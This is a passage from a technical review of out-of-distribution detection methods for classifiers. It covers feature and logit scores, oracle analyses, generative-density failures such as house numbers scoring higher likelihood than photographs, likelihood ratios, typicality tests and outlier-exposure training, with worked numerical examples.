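The far columns are the best argument for post-hoc detection, because an operator can get an AUROC of 0.93 or more on either network without retraining. But even the best far result in the table (Mahalanobis++ on ResNet-50) has an FPR@95 of 20%.

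The best score also differs between the columns. Energy does much better than Mahalanobis on ResNet-50 but much worse on ViT-B/16. Mahalanobis++ only adds a step that rescales the features to a common length before computing the distance, yet this raises the far AUROC on ResNet-50 from 0.74 to 0.95. Changing the unusual data can matter as much as changing the network. In *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), Mahalanobis missed 93% of one set of scene photographs given to a CIFAR classifier, while energy missed 5%. On pictures of textures, both missed 39%.

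No score does better than 0.80 in the near columns. Shin and Kim's explanation is that a near input activates the features typical of its predicted class much as an ordinary input would, whereas a far input mostly fails to activate them.

### The case that these scores answer the wrong questions

According to Li and colleagues, feature scores measure whether an input's features are far from those seen in training, and logit scores measure whether the classifier is uncertain which of its labels applies. Neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution, so a score can measure either of these perfectly and still be a bad detector.

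The test with dogs described earlier shows how a classifier's features can limit a detector that uses them. Li and colleagues report that the network classified aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, which is good by the usual standard. But its features for dogs and cats overlapped almost entirely, so the Mahalanobis score barely beat guessing, and no other distance measure would have done much better.

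To find out how much of a detector's error comes from this kind of overlap, they built what they call an oracle. They used four networks trained on ImageNet and three unusual datasets: Textures, the plant and animal photographs of iNaturalist, and ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from categories outside the usual 1,000. For each combination of network and dataset, they trained a linear classifier to separate ordinary from unusual features and tested it on features it had not seen. The classifier learned from labelled examples of both, which a real detector doesn't have. They reason that if even the oracle can't separate the two groups, the features lack the information needed to do so.

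For a second comparison, they found the main directions of variation in the ordinary and unusual features combined, kept the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the best result, and computed the Mahalanobis score in those directions alone. This shows how much less well the score works when it includes directions that don't help.

With invented numbers, suppose the plain Mahalanobis score has an AUROC of 0.70, the version with selected directions 0.82, and the oracle 0.90. The total error is 1 − 0.70 = 0.30, which splits as follows:

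- 1 − 0.90 = 0.10 comes from indistinguishable features
- 0.82 − 0.70 = 0.12 comes from irrelevant features
- 0.90 − 0.82 = 0.08 remains unexplained

In the real measurements, the oracle couldn't clearly separate ordinary from unusual images on the harder datasets. Selecting the best directions raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, and for the vision transformers it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. So the features contained much useful information, but a detector fitted to ordinary data couldn't identify the directions that held it. The designer also couldn't find the right directions once and reuse them. For one transformer, the directions that helped most against ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist.

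Li and colleagues call the oracle's remaining error irreducible, meaning that no feature-based method could remove it. This claim is too strong, because the oracle is linear and a detector needn't be. In the earlier one-dimensional example, if the unusual inputs are split evenly between the right-hand and left-hand curves, every linear score has an AUROC of 0.5, while distance from zero still reaches 0.855. With hundreds of features, a linear classifier has many more directions along which to separate the inputs, so the oracle may well be close to the true limit, but the experiment doesn't show that it is the limit.

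The oracle's performance could also be inflated. It trains and tests on images from the same unusual dataset, so it may learn to recognize that dataset's style of photograph instead of its new objects. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) traces an inflated gain in detection to this kind of confusion. If the same confusion improves the oracle's results, the share of error due to indistinguishable features is larger than Li and colleagues estimate.

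Logit scores inherit the overlap problem because the logits are computed from the features. In addition, a classifier can give confident answers on unusual inputs. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and showed it dogs. It classified many dogs as trucks, about as confidently as it classified real trucks. On the "striped" category of Textures, every logit score they tried performed close to chance for networks trained on ImageNet.

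Such confident answers are why logit scores missed, on average, more than 60% of unusual images across 14 ImageNet networks. MSP missed 66.5%. These miss rates are poor for a safety device, but a detector guessing at random would miss 95%, so the scores do contain information.

The other problem is that ordinary inputs can be ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so a classifier can reasonably be unsure which label to give. Li and colleagues selected such photographs using human annotations that list every valid label. The AUROC for telling them apart from ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6. Replacing MSP with the largest logit or the energy helps with the husky in the earlier example, but it didn't solve the problem in these measurements.

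Li and colleagues found similar failures in language. They tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. It was 96.3% accurate on ordinary test data. On SNLI, a dataset whose sentences come from image captions, the logit scores missed 95% to 96% of the unusual inputs, the same as guessing. On QNLI, a dataset built from questions about Wikipedia articles, they missed 83% to 88%.

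The SNLI result is less serious than it looks. SNLI has the same task and the same three labels, so this is covariate shift, and an operator who wants correct answers on captions might be glad that the detector didn't flag them. QNLI is a different task, deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, so missing more than four-fifths of its inputs is harder to excuse.

### Replies to the argument

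Few researchers have answered Li and colleagues directly. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) accepts that there is a gap between oracles and real detectors and measures it on images, text and scanned documents. The oracle here uses 77 numbers that summarize how a network responds when parts of it are switched off. The gap is the oracle's AUROC minus that of the best detector fitted only to ordinary data.

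The gap between the oracle and the best detector was 0.001 for a CIFAR-10 network shown house numbers, and between 0.02 and 0.10 in most near cases. It was largest when a discussion group about Apple computers was held out from a collection of such groups. There the oracle reached 0.88 and the best detector 0.60. By this measure, the problem Li and colleagues describe is real but often small.

The small gaps don't prove that the detectors leave little information unused. The oracle was given only the 77-number summary, while some detectors had the network's full features, which is how a detector could beat the oracle in one setting. Balachandran also withdrew an earlier finding that the gap grows as the unusual inputs get nearer. The correlation had been −0.79, but the measure of nearness was itself a detection score, and with an independent measure the correlation was only −0.035. An operator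 therefore can't assume that detectors fall furthest short of the oracle on the near cases.

Balachandran's mathematics supports Li and colleagues on one point. Suppose the unusual features have the same covariance Σ as the ordinary ones but are shifted by Δ. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC then depends only on the covariance-adjusted length of the shift, ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ, and not on its direction. An oracle can learn the direction from examples of unusual data, but a detector fitted only to ordinary data cannot.

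Denipitiyage, Menon and colleagues (2026) offer a more optimistic theory in *Mining the Shadows*. They use the classifier's ranking of the classes below its top choice. If a classifier labels an image "dog" but gives low scores to "wolf" and "coyote", this is evidence that the image isn't a dog, even if the "dog" score is high. To explain why this could work, they assume that an ordinary input has features particular to its class and features shared with related classes, while an unusual input has only a weakened copy of some class's particular features. Under these assumptions, they prove that, on average and to a first approximation, a linear classifier trained with a squared-error loss ranks the remaining classes for unusual inputs in the reverse of their order for ordinary inputs.

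This qualifies the claim that logits only express uncertainty about the label. But the theory also shows that the signal may be weak compared with the noise, and the result depends heavily on the assumption. The assumption excludes unusual inputs that also share the related-class features, as one would expect of a dog shown to a classifier trained on cats and several similar animals.

Denipitiyage and colleagues also retrained networks to strengthen the ranking signal. With a score based on the gap between the largest logit and the rest, the miss rate on near inputs fell from 61% to 30% for CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, it fell only from 55% to 53%, and for a 200-class version of ImageNet from 55% to 52%.

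### Confidence far from the training data

Hein and colleagues' theorem about ReLU networks concerns the opposite extreme, inputs very far from the training data, and it matters more for some scores than for others.

Suppose that when an input is multiplied by α, the logits become 2α + 1 for cat and 1.5α + 3 for dog. At α = 1 they are 3 and 4.5, and the classifier picks dog with 82% confidence. At α = 10 they are 21 and 18, and it picks cat with 95% confidence. At α = 20 they are 41 and 33, and its confidence in cat is 99.97%. Dividing the logits by a constant temperature, a common way to soften overconfident predictions, only raises the α needed to reach such high confidence. Hein and colleagues note that such rescaling will not detect these inputs.

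The largest logit and the energy fail here too, since the top logit climbs from 4.5 to 41 and the input looks more ordinary at every step. They would succeed only if all the logits eventually fell. The Mahalanobis score eventually flags the input unless the features stop changing. In a ReLU network, the features also change at constant rates far from the data, so their distance from every class centre grows without limit. Rescaling the features to a common length, as in Mahalanobis++, removes this guarantee, because the rescaled features approach a fixed direction that may be close to a class centre. Rescaling helped a lot on ResNet-50, but image benchmarks can't test for this weakness because pixel values are bounded. It could matter for sensor readings or financial data, which may have no such bounds.

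### Combining scores

Designers have tried combining scores, estimating model uncertainty, and using larger networks with broader pretraining, all without supplying example outliers or adding an "unknown" class.

Combining feature scores and logit scores should help if they fail on different inputs. Li and colleagues tested this by adding a normalized Mahalanobis score to a normalized MSP. The sum beat both of its parts on Textures for some networks, but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM didn't consistently beat the simpler scores either. Both parts of a hybrid score depend on the same features, so neither can distinguish a dog from a cat when their features coincide.

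Shin and Kim have since reported steadier gains. For each class, they pick the 16 directions in which that class's features are most active, and measure how unusual an input is within the directions of its predicted class. They put this measure and an existing detector's score on a common scale, then add half of the measure to the score. On near inputs, this raised the AUROC of all 18 detectors they tried, on all seven networks. For MSP on ViT-B/16, the AUROC rose from 0.74 to 0.78 and the miss rate fell from 82% to 69%. For Mahalanobis++, which was already better, the AUROC rose from 0.80 to 0.81 and the miss rate fell from 66% to 64%, with a slight loss on far inputs. The result contradicts the idea that hybrids help only on selected datasets, but even the better of these two detectors still misses most near inputs.

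### Ensembles and Bayesian uncertainty

An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately on the same data. Bayesian methods do something similar by keeping a whole distribution over the network's parameters. Both make it possible to divide uncertainty, measured by entropy (how evenly the probability is spread), into two parts:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + disagreement.

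If two networks both give a picture 50% cat and 50% dog, their average prediction has an entropy of 0.69. Each network's own prediction has the same entropy, so the disagreement, which is the difference between these entropies, is zero. If one network gives a second picture 90% cat and the other gives it 90% dog, the average is still 50–50, with an entropy of 0.69, but each network's own entropy is only 0.33, so the disagreement is 0.37. A detector based on disagreement would accept the first picture, which might just be a blurry photo of a pet, and flag the second. It can handle ambiguous ordinary images in a way that MSP can't.

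Li and colleagues object that disagreement between networks is still about which label applies. Networks trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks may all agree that a dog is a cat. They also point out that disagreement shrinks as training data accumulate and disappears with unlimited data, because the parameters become certain, yet unusual inputs still exist. To test this, they trained a Bayesian final layer on features from an ImageNet network to classify aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, detection got worse and approached that of an ordinary, non-Bayesian layer.

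More data removes the warning for inputs like the dog, whose features fall where the training data are dense, but not for inputs that differ in directions the training data never use. In a simple Bayesian linear model with unit prior variance and unit noise, the uncertainty about a weight after n examples is 1/(1 + ns²), where s² is the average squared value of the feature it multiplies. With 10,000 examples and s² = 1, the uncertainty is about 0.0001. If the feature is always zero in the ordinary data, the uncertainty stays at 1 however many examples there are, so an unusual input that activates the feature would still produce disagreement.

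### Larger networks and wider pretraining

Pretraining on a wide range of images can teach a network features that its final task doesn't need. A network pretrained on images of many animals is more likely to represent the difference between a cat and a dog, even if its final task involves only cats.

Li and colleagues' measurements support this more than their paper's title suggests. On ImageNet-OOD, MSP missed 83% of images with ResNet-18, a small network trained only on ImageNet. With the largest version of DINOv2, a network pretrained without labels on images from the internet, MSP missed 56% and the largest-logit score missed 45%. On Textures, the largest-logit score's miss rate fell from 57% to 34%. Across 54 networks, those that were more accurate on ImageNet were generally better at detection, but above about 75% accuracy the results on ImageNet-OOD varied more and depended on the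 pretraining data. The training recipe also matters. When Krumpl and colleagues varied only how one architecture was trained, detection first improved and then worsened as accuracy rose.

Li and colleagues call extensive pretraining a useful intervention but object that it doesn't remove the mismatch. Even with the largest DINOv2 network, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5 percentage points short of perfect, and the best real detector was well below the oracle. Some gains may also come from earlier exposure to the supposedly unusual categories, because the networks that did best on ImageNet-OOD had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its images.

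These detectors still perform poorly on newer and larger networks. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) takes its unusual images from ImageNet's own validation set, which should make it hard for a detector to succeed by recognizing a different style of photograph. It tests 21 post-hoc detectors on eight networks, including the 7-billion-parameter DINOv3. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary images, every combination of detector and network accepted most of the unusual ones.

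How much pretraining helps depends heavily on how the unusual images differ from the training data. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) applied the Mahalanobis score to the features of a small DINOv2 network on eight specialized datasets, such as satellite images, food and rocks. On average, the detector missed 1.1% of images from entirely different domains, but 81% of images of new classes from the same domain. For a classifier of colon tissue under the microscope, it missed 0.35% of the images from other domains and all of the images of new tissue types.

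## Scores from a model of the data's density

A classifier learns only what it needs to tell its classes apart, and every score computed from it inherits that limit. A generative model instead learns to describe whole inputs. From ordinary data it estimates a density p(x), and the detector flags any input whose density is low:

S(x) = −log p(x).

Christopher Bishop proposed this approach in 1994. It needs no class labels, and it seems to answer Li and colleagues' objection to classifier scores, because density depends on the training distribution, not on which label applies.

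Researchers have tried it with several kinds of model. A normalizing flow, such as Glow, turns an image x into an equally long list of numbers f(x) through invertible steps, and training makes those numbers resemble draws from a bell curve. The density is then

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|,

where p_z is the bell curve's density and the last term accounts for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. An autoregressive model, such as PixelCNN, predicts each pixel from the ones before it and multiplies the predicted probabilities. A variational autoencoder (VAE) reconstructs an image from a short code, and gives only an approximate density. All of them learn by raising the average log-density of the training data.

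### House numbers that look more ordinary than photographs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) that this score can rank inputs in the wrong order. They trained Glow on one collection of images, then measured the likelihood it assigned to new images from that collection and to images from another. The figures are in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

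| Training images | New ordinary images | Unusual images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN house numbers) |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap in the first row adds up to about 3,300 bits per picture in favour of the house numbers. A detector that uses this score does far worse than guessing. *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) reports an AUROC of 0.083 for house numbers and 0.001 for handwritten digits with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10.

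PixelCNN and a VAE failed in the same way. With Glow, the gap lasted throughout training, and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models barely changed it. In the reverse case, a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood than house numbers. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

### Density and volume

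Even a perfect density model can behave like this. Suppose ordinary inputs have 1,000 coordinates and follow N(0, I), meaning that each coordinate is an independent draw from the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The unusual inputs follow N(0, 0.25 I), which has the same centre and half the spread. The model has learned the ordinary distribution exactly, so its log-density, in natural-log units called nats, is

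log p(x) = −500 log 2π − ½‖x‖².

The squared length ‖x‖² averages 1,000 for ordinary inputs and 250 for unusual ones. The average log-density is therefore −919 − 500 = −1,419 for ordinary inputs and −919 − 125 = −1,044 for unusual ones, which is 375 nats higher. The gap between a random ordinary input and a random unusual one has a standard deviation of only about 23 nats, so the AUROC is practically zero.

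Yet the model would almost never generate one of these unusual inputs. Density is probability per unit of volume, and in 1,000 dimensions most of the volume lies far from the centre. Ordinary inputs lie about √1000 ≈ 31.6 units from the centre, and the unusual ones about 15.8. Halving the distance multiplies the density by e³⁷⁵, or about 10^163. But a ball of half the radius has 2^−1000 of the volume, or about 10^−301. The loss of volume outweighs the gain in density, so the chance that an ordinary input falls within 15.8 units of the centre is below 10^−138.

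In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019), the same group proposed that this happens with images. They recommend checking whether an input belongs to the model's typical set, which consists of inputs whose −log p(x) is close to its average value, the entropy. In the example, the typical set is a thin shell about 31.6 units from the centre, and it excludes the centre, where density is highest. The idea fits the observation that Glow trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything resembling a house number.

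Nalisnick and colleagues' 2018 measurements support the comparison. Images of house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs have similar average pixel values, but the values vary less in the house numbers. For a simplified Glow whose stretching term is constant, they derived an approximation that predicts a higher likelihood for house numbers whatever the model's parameters. It also predicts that greying an image raises its likelihood, because greying moves pixels towards the middle value, and the likelihood did rise when they greyed images.

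### Complexity and entropy

Serrà and colleagues propose image complexity as the explanation. When they averaged images of random noise over larger and larger blocks, until each image was a single colour, the likelihood rose at each step. They then estimated the complexity of real images by their size after lossless compression, using compressors such as PNG. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was below −0.9, so ranking images by likelihood gave much the same order as ranking them by compressed size, smallest first.

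Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, give a similar account for whole datasets. If unusual inputs follow a distribution Q, their average log-density under the model p is

−KL(Q‖p) − H(Q).

KL(Q‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly p describes Q, and H(Q) is the entropy of Q. In the 1,000-dimensional example, the model's poor fit to the unusual data lowers their average log-likelihood by 318 nats relative to the ordinary data, but their lower entropy raises it by 693, which gives the net gain of 375 nats found above. Photographs are more varied than house numbers, so the entropy term also explains why the failure goes in only one direction. However, Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure the two terms on real images, because entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions.

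### Architecture and coordinates

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, attribute the failure to the design of the model. They found that flows learn correlations between neighbouring pixels, which many kinds of image share, and that changing a flow's layers can steer it towards learning the content of the training images. This explains why a model might assign high likelihood to images of house numbers without having seen any. The design of flow layers can't be the whole explanation, because PixelCNN and VAEs fail too, but the choice of model still matters. When Glow was trained on photographs of faces, its likelihoods for faces and CIFAR-10 pictures overlapped almost completely, while the overlap was less extreme with PixelCNN and a VAE.

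*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) raises a problem that no improvement in the model would solve. Density depends on the coordinates that describe the input. For example, if an ordinary input is a number x between 0 and 1 with density 2x, the density is 0.2 at x = 0.1 and 1.8 at x = 0.9, so 0.1 looks more unusual. Recording the same inputs as z = x⁴ loses no information, but it divides the density by the slope 4x³. The two densities become 50 and 0.62, which reverses the ranking.

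Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of coordinates can give every input any desired density. Another change makes the density constant, so that neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can single out any input. They argue that whether an input is anomalous should not depend on the choice of coordinates. This undermines the idea that "unusual" means low density, but it doesn't explain why house numbers in particular get such high densities in ordinary pixel coordinates.

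### Would a perfect model solve the problem?

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath think the models estimate the density wrongly. If the distributions of CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers don't overlap, a perfect density model would tell them apart perfectly, so any high density at a house number is an estimation error. The explanation based on typical sets requires the two distributions to overlap, which Zhang and colleagues find implausible.

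Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem partly agree, accepting that poor fit may be part of the problem. If the supports were disjoint and the model perfect, KL(Q‖p) would be infinite, but real models don't give images of house numbers a log-density of minus infinity. Le Lan and Dinh assume that the density is positive everywhere, which rules out the case in which a perfect model succeeds. So the disagreement is largely about whether the supports overlap, which we can't determine from a finite sample.

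The effects of entropy and estimation error can also combine. Suppose the ordinary and unusual data have disjoint supports but the same entropies as in the 1,000-dimensional example, and the model is perfect except that it reserves a probability of 10^−100 for the unusual distribution. This error lowers the log-likelihood of ordinary data by about 10^−100 nats, which is too little for any test to detect. The small reserved probability lowers the log-likelihood of the unusual data by log 10^100 = 230 nats, but their lower entropy raises it by 693, so they score 463 nats higher than the ordinary data. A model can therefore have an excellent likelihood on held-out ordinary images and almost never generate a house number, while its density still ranks house numbers as more ordinary than photographs.

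*Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) uses many plausible density models instead of one to account for estimation error, since all of them are compatible with the same training data. The five averaged Glow models are at most weak evidence against this idea, because an average hides how much the models disagree.

### Likelihood ratios

One way to repair the score is to compare two densities:

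S(x) = log r(x) − log p(x),

where r is the density under a reference model that stands in for the unusual data. If r is their true distribution, this is the best possible score, as noted earlier. With r = N(0, 0.25 I) in the 1,000-dimensional example, the score averages 318 for unusual inputs and −807 for ordinary ones, which is the right order.

The designer seldom knows the true distribution, so each method substitutes something else and brings in an assumption:

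- **A background model.** Jie Ren and colleagues trained r on ordinary images after random changes meant to destroy the object and keep the background. This assumes that the background is what misleads the plain score, and that both models describe it equally well.
- **A compressor.** Serrà and colleagues use r(x) = 2^−L(x), where L(x) is the compressed size in bits. The detector flags an image if the compressor describes it more briefly than the trained model does. This assumes that a general-purpose compressor is a fair model of unusual images.
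- **A model of miscellaneous images.** Robin Schirrmeister and colleagues trained r on a large general collection, which assumes that the unusual inputs will resemble that collection.

With the compressor, Serrà and colleagues raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.083 to 0.950 on Glow. The AUROC for CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble CIFAR-10's but show other classes, rose less, from 0.58 to 0.74. Even 0.74 overstates the method's performance, because the comparison was with training images. New CIFAR-10 images, which a detector should treat as ordinary, had an AUROC of 0.62 in the same comparison, where 0.5 would be ideal.

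Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem explain that ratios help because the entropy of the unusual data cancels out, leaving an average score of KL(Q‖p) − KL(Q‖r) over that data. The effect of a change of coordinates also cancels, because it divides both densities by the same factor.

Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML Researchers Believe about OOD Detection*, object to calling ratios a fix. If a share α of all inputs is unusual and R = r(x)/p(x), then Bayes' rule gives

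P(unusual | x) = 1 / (1 + (1 − α)/(αR)),

which rises with R. The ratio is therefore the principled score, and plain density is the special case in which r is constant. This also makes sense of Le Lan and Dinh's result: a designer who thresholds the density is assuming that unusual inputs are spread evenly, and "evenly" means something different for x than for x⁴.

The principle holds only for the r that the designer chose. Suppose the unusual inputs in the 1,000-dimensional example came from N(0, 4I), which is more spread out than the ordinary data. Plain density would catch them easily, with a gap of 1,500 nats. The ratio with r = N(0, 0.25 I) would average −5,307, so they would look far more ordinary than the ordinary inputs.

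Real detectors make similar trades. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) reports these AUROCs for a VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST:

| Unusual images | Plain likelihood | Background ratio | Compressor ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| SVHN house numbers | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| LSUN scenes | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| Noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.49 |

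Both ratios fix the well-known failure on digits, but each misses something that the plain score caught. This loss can be avoided on these datasets, since the paper's own method stayed above 0.88 on all eight that it tried. Still, an operator who adopts a ratio to fix a known failure should retest the cases that used to work. Zhang and Wischik leave open how to choose an r that works against many kinds of unusual data. They suspect that real auxiliary images do well because they resemble, or overlap with, the test images.

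### Typicality tests

A typicality test keeps the single density model but flags likelihoods that are too high as well as too low. Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) estimate the entropy H by averaging −log p(x) over the training data. For a batch of M new inputs, the score is

S = |average of −log p(x) over the batch − H|.

The threshold is set by drawing many random batches from held-out ordinary data and choosing a value that 99% of them score below. In the 1,000-dimensional example, the unusual inputs are on average 375 nats from H, so even one would stand out.

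Real images need larger batches because their likelihoods overlap. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten. Testing in batches relies on unusual inputs arriving together. It helps an operator whose new camera has changed every picture, but not one who needs to catch a single odd picture among many normal ones.

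The test also assumes that unusual inputs differ in average likelihood. With Glow trained on faces, CIFAR-10 pictures were on average closer to H than new faces were, so no threshold could flag them without also flagging the faces. With CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data, the test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each. The test can't detect the missing minus signs in the earlier example at any batch size, because they leave every density unchanged.

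Li and colleagues add that whether a point is typical depends on what one measures. The point at the centre of the 1,000-dimensional bell curve is extremely atypical in length, but the average of its coordinates is typical, because that average is close to 0 for ordinary inputs too.

It is also unclear what a successful typicality test implies about the underlying model. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) found that a generalized version of the test worked well in the usual comparisons, and concluded that the earlier failures did not necessarily mean the model was bad. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath answer that such tests may succeed by correcting for the model's errors.

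### When better density models detect worse

Li and colleagues found that improving a density model does not necessarily improve detection, so estimation error is not the only obstacle. Their simplest example uses the earlier pair of curves, N(0,1) for ordinary inputs and N(2,1) for unusual ones, with N(μ,1) as the model. The correct model, with μ = 0, ranks inputs by distance from zero (AUROC 0.855). With μ = −10 the model is badly wrong, but nearly every input lies to the right of its mean, so its density ranks inputs by x itself. This ranking does better (0.921) only because the model's mean happens to be wrong in the direction away from the unusual inputs.

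They found the same conflict with real features. They modelled the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50 with one bell curve per class, the model behind the Mahalanobis score, and gradually replaced the fitted covariance with the identity matrix. The likelihood of ordinary data fell, while the AUROC against ImageNet-OOD rose at every step. They also trained flows of various sizes on photographs of faces and used them to detect CIFAR-10 pictures. The flows with the lowest likelihoods detected poorly, but beyond some point higher likelihood made detection worse.

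These experiments cover few datasets and use plain density as the score. Serrà and colleagues found that detection with the compressor ratio tended to improve as the generative model grew, so a better density model may still help a detector that doesn't use plain density as its score.

Li and colleagues also tested the Diffusion Transformer, a much stronger image generator trained on ImageNet. A diffusion model learns to recover images from noisy versions of them, and its error at this task, the diffusion loss, gives an approximate bound on −log p(x). As a detection score, the loss worked reasonably well on iNaturalist's images of plants and animals but failed badly on Textures. The model could often reconstruct noisy pictures of textures accurately although it had not trained on them. Li and colleagues attribute this to the same focus on low-level pixel patterns that Kirichenko and colleagues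 found in flows.

One proposal is to model a coarser description of the input that keeps only the differences that matter. Suppose half of the ordinary pictures show dogs, spread evenly over 1,000 breeds, and half show cats, spread evenly over 10. A model that learns the frequency of each breed gives each dog breed a hundredth of the probability of each cat breed, so every dog looks more unusual than every cat. Modelling only "dog" and "cat" removes this difference. This suits an operator who wants to detect other animals, but it would be useless for detecting a new breed of dog.

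## Training or tuning a detector on example outliers

The detectors described so far learn only from ordinary inputs, so their designers have to guess how unusual inputs will differ. Designers can replace some of this guesswork with data by collecting example outliers, such as photographs of things outside the classifier's categories. They can't collect every kind of unusual input, so they hope the detector will learn to recognize novelty in general from a sample. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) argued for this approach and proposed training on existing large, varied collections of images and text.

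### Three ways to use outliers

Outlier exposure trains the classifier itself to be unsure about the outliers. With K classes, the training loss is

average of [−log p_y(x)] + β × average of [−(1/K) Σ log p_k(x′)].

The first average runs over ordinary inputs x with label y and is the usual classification loss. The second runs over outliers x′ and is lowest when the network gives every class a probability of 1/K. β sets the balance between them. The second term is 2.51 for the aeroplane that a cat-and-dog classifier classified as a dog with 99.3% confidence, and would fall to 0.69 if the classifier gave each animal 50%. The detector can still use the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as its score, since only the network has changed.

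Liu and colleagues, who proposed the energy score, also have a version that penalizes ordinary inputs with energy above a margin m_in and outliers with energy below a margin m_out:

max(0, E(x) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(x′))².

This penalty ties down the overall level of the logits, which ordinary training leaves free.

The second method gives the classifier one more output for an "unknown" class, and the designer labels every example outlier K + 1. The loss for an outlier is −log p_{K+1}(x′), and the detector's score is p_{K+1}(x).

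A fitted combiner leaves the network as it is. The designer takes a list of numbers u₁(x) to u_m(x), which may be several detection scores or the network's features, and fits a weight for each:

S(x) = w₁u₁(x) + … + w_m u_m(x).

A standard linear rule uses the weights w = Σ⁻¹(μ_out − μ_in), where μ_out and μ_in are the mean vectors for outliers and ordinary inputs, and Σ is their shared covariance matrix.

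In the ideal case, all three methods rank inputs by the likelihood ratio R = r(x)/p(x), where r is the density of the example outliers and p is that of the ordinary data. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the unknown class gets a probability of βR/(1 + βR), where β is again the weight on outliers. Under outlier exposure, an input whose correct class is certain gets a top probability of (1 + βR/K)/(1 + βR). With ten classes and β = 0.5, that probability is 0.996 when R = 0.01 and 0.12 when R = 100. The linear combiner gives the same ranking if both groups form bell curves with equal covariance. The example outliers therefore supply the r that a likelihood-ratio detector needs. The resulting detector is the best possible one for those outliers, but it may do badly on others, just as the compressor ratio fixed the failure on digits but could no longer detect noise.

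### Holding out images or holding out a dataset

Designers usually test a detector fitted this way on outlier images kept out of training, so it can't pass by memorizing images. But if the test images come from the same dataset as the training outliers, a detector that has only learned to recognize that dataset will still pass.

In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Donghoon Lee and Shinjin Kang (2026) measured how much better a detector scores when it is fitted on the same outlier dataset it is tested on. They used 11 networks trained on ImageNet, with five outlier datasets, and six architectures trained on CIFAR-100, with six outlier datasets. For each outlier dataset, they ran two tests on the same images, which were half of the ordinary validation images and half of that outlier dataset. In the first test, they fitted the detector using the other half of the same outlier dataset. In the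 second, they fitted it using images from all the other outlier datasets instead. They call the drop in AUROC from the first test to the second the inflation.

| What the designer fits | Fitted numbers | ImageNet, new images | ImageNet, new dataset | CIFAR-100, new images | CIFAR-100, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| One constant, chosen on the test dataset | 1 | 0.899 | 0.894 | 0.823 | 0.808 |
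| Linear fit on 13 scores | 13 | 0.921 | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.804 |
| Neural network on 13 scores | about 140,000 | 0.934 | 0.898 | 0.876 | 0.798 |
| Linear fit on features | about 1,000 | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |
| Neural network on features | about 660,000 | 0.991 | 0.914 | 0.942 | 0.745 |

The first row shows a score with no constants to tune. It measures the Mahalanobis distance from an input to every class centre, and rates the input as unusual if the nearest centre is far away or if the distances are all similar.

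On ImageNet, the linear fit on features has an AUROC of 0.989 when tested on a dataset it has seen, but only 0.917 on one it has not. Only about a quarter of its apparent gain over the first row remains. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC falls from 0.945 to 0.747, so using outliers made the detector worse than a score that never used any.

The difference is even larger at a working threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images. On ImageNet, the linear fit on features appears to miss 5% of the unusual images, but 35% when the dataset is new. On CIFAR-100, the miss rates are 26% and 80%.

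### Why the fit learns the dataset

For example, suppose three outlier datasets each differ from the ordinary data by 1 unit in a shared direction, which represents novelty, and by 2 units in a direction unique to that dataset, which might reflect a style of photograph or a particular kind of object. Their shifts are (1, 2, 0, 0), (1, 0, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 2), and the variance is 1 in every direction.

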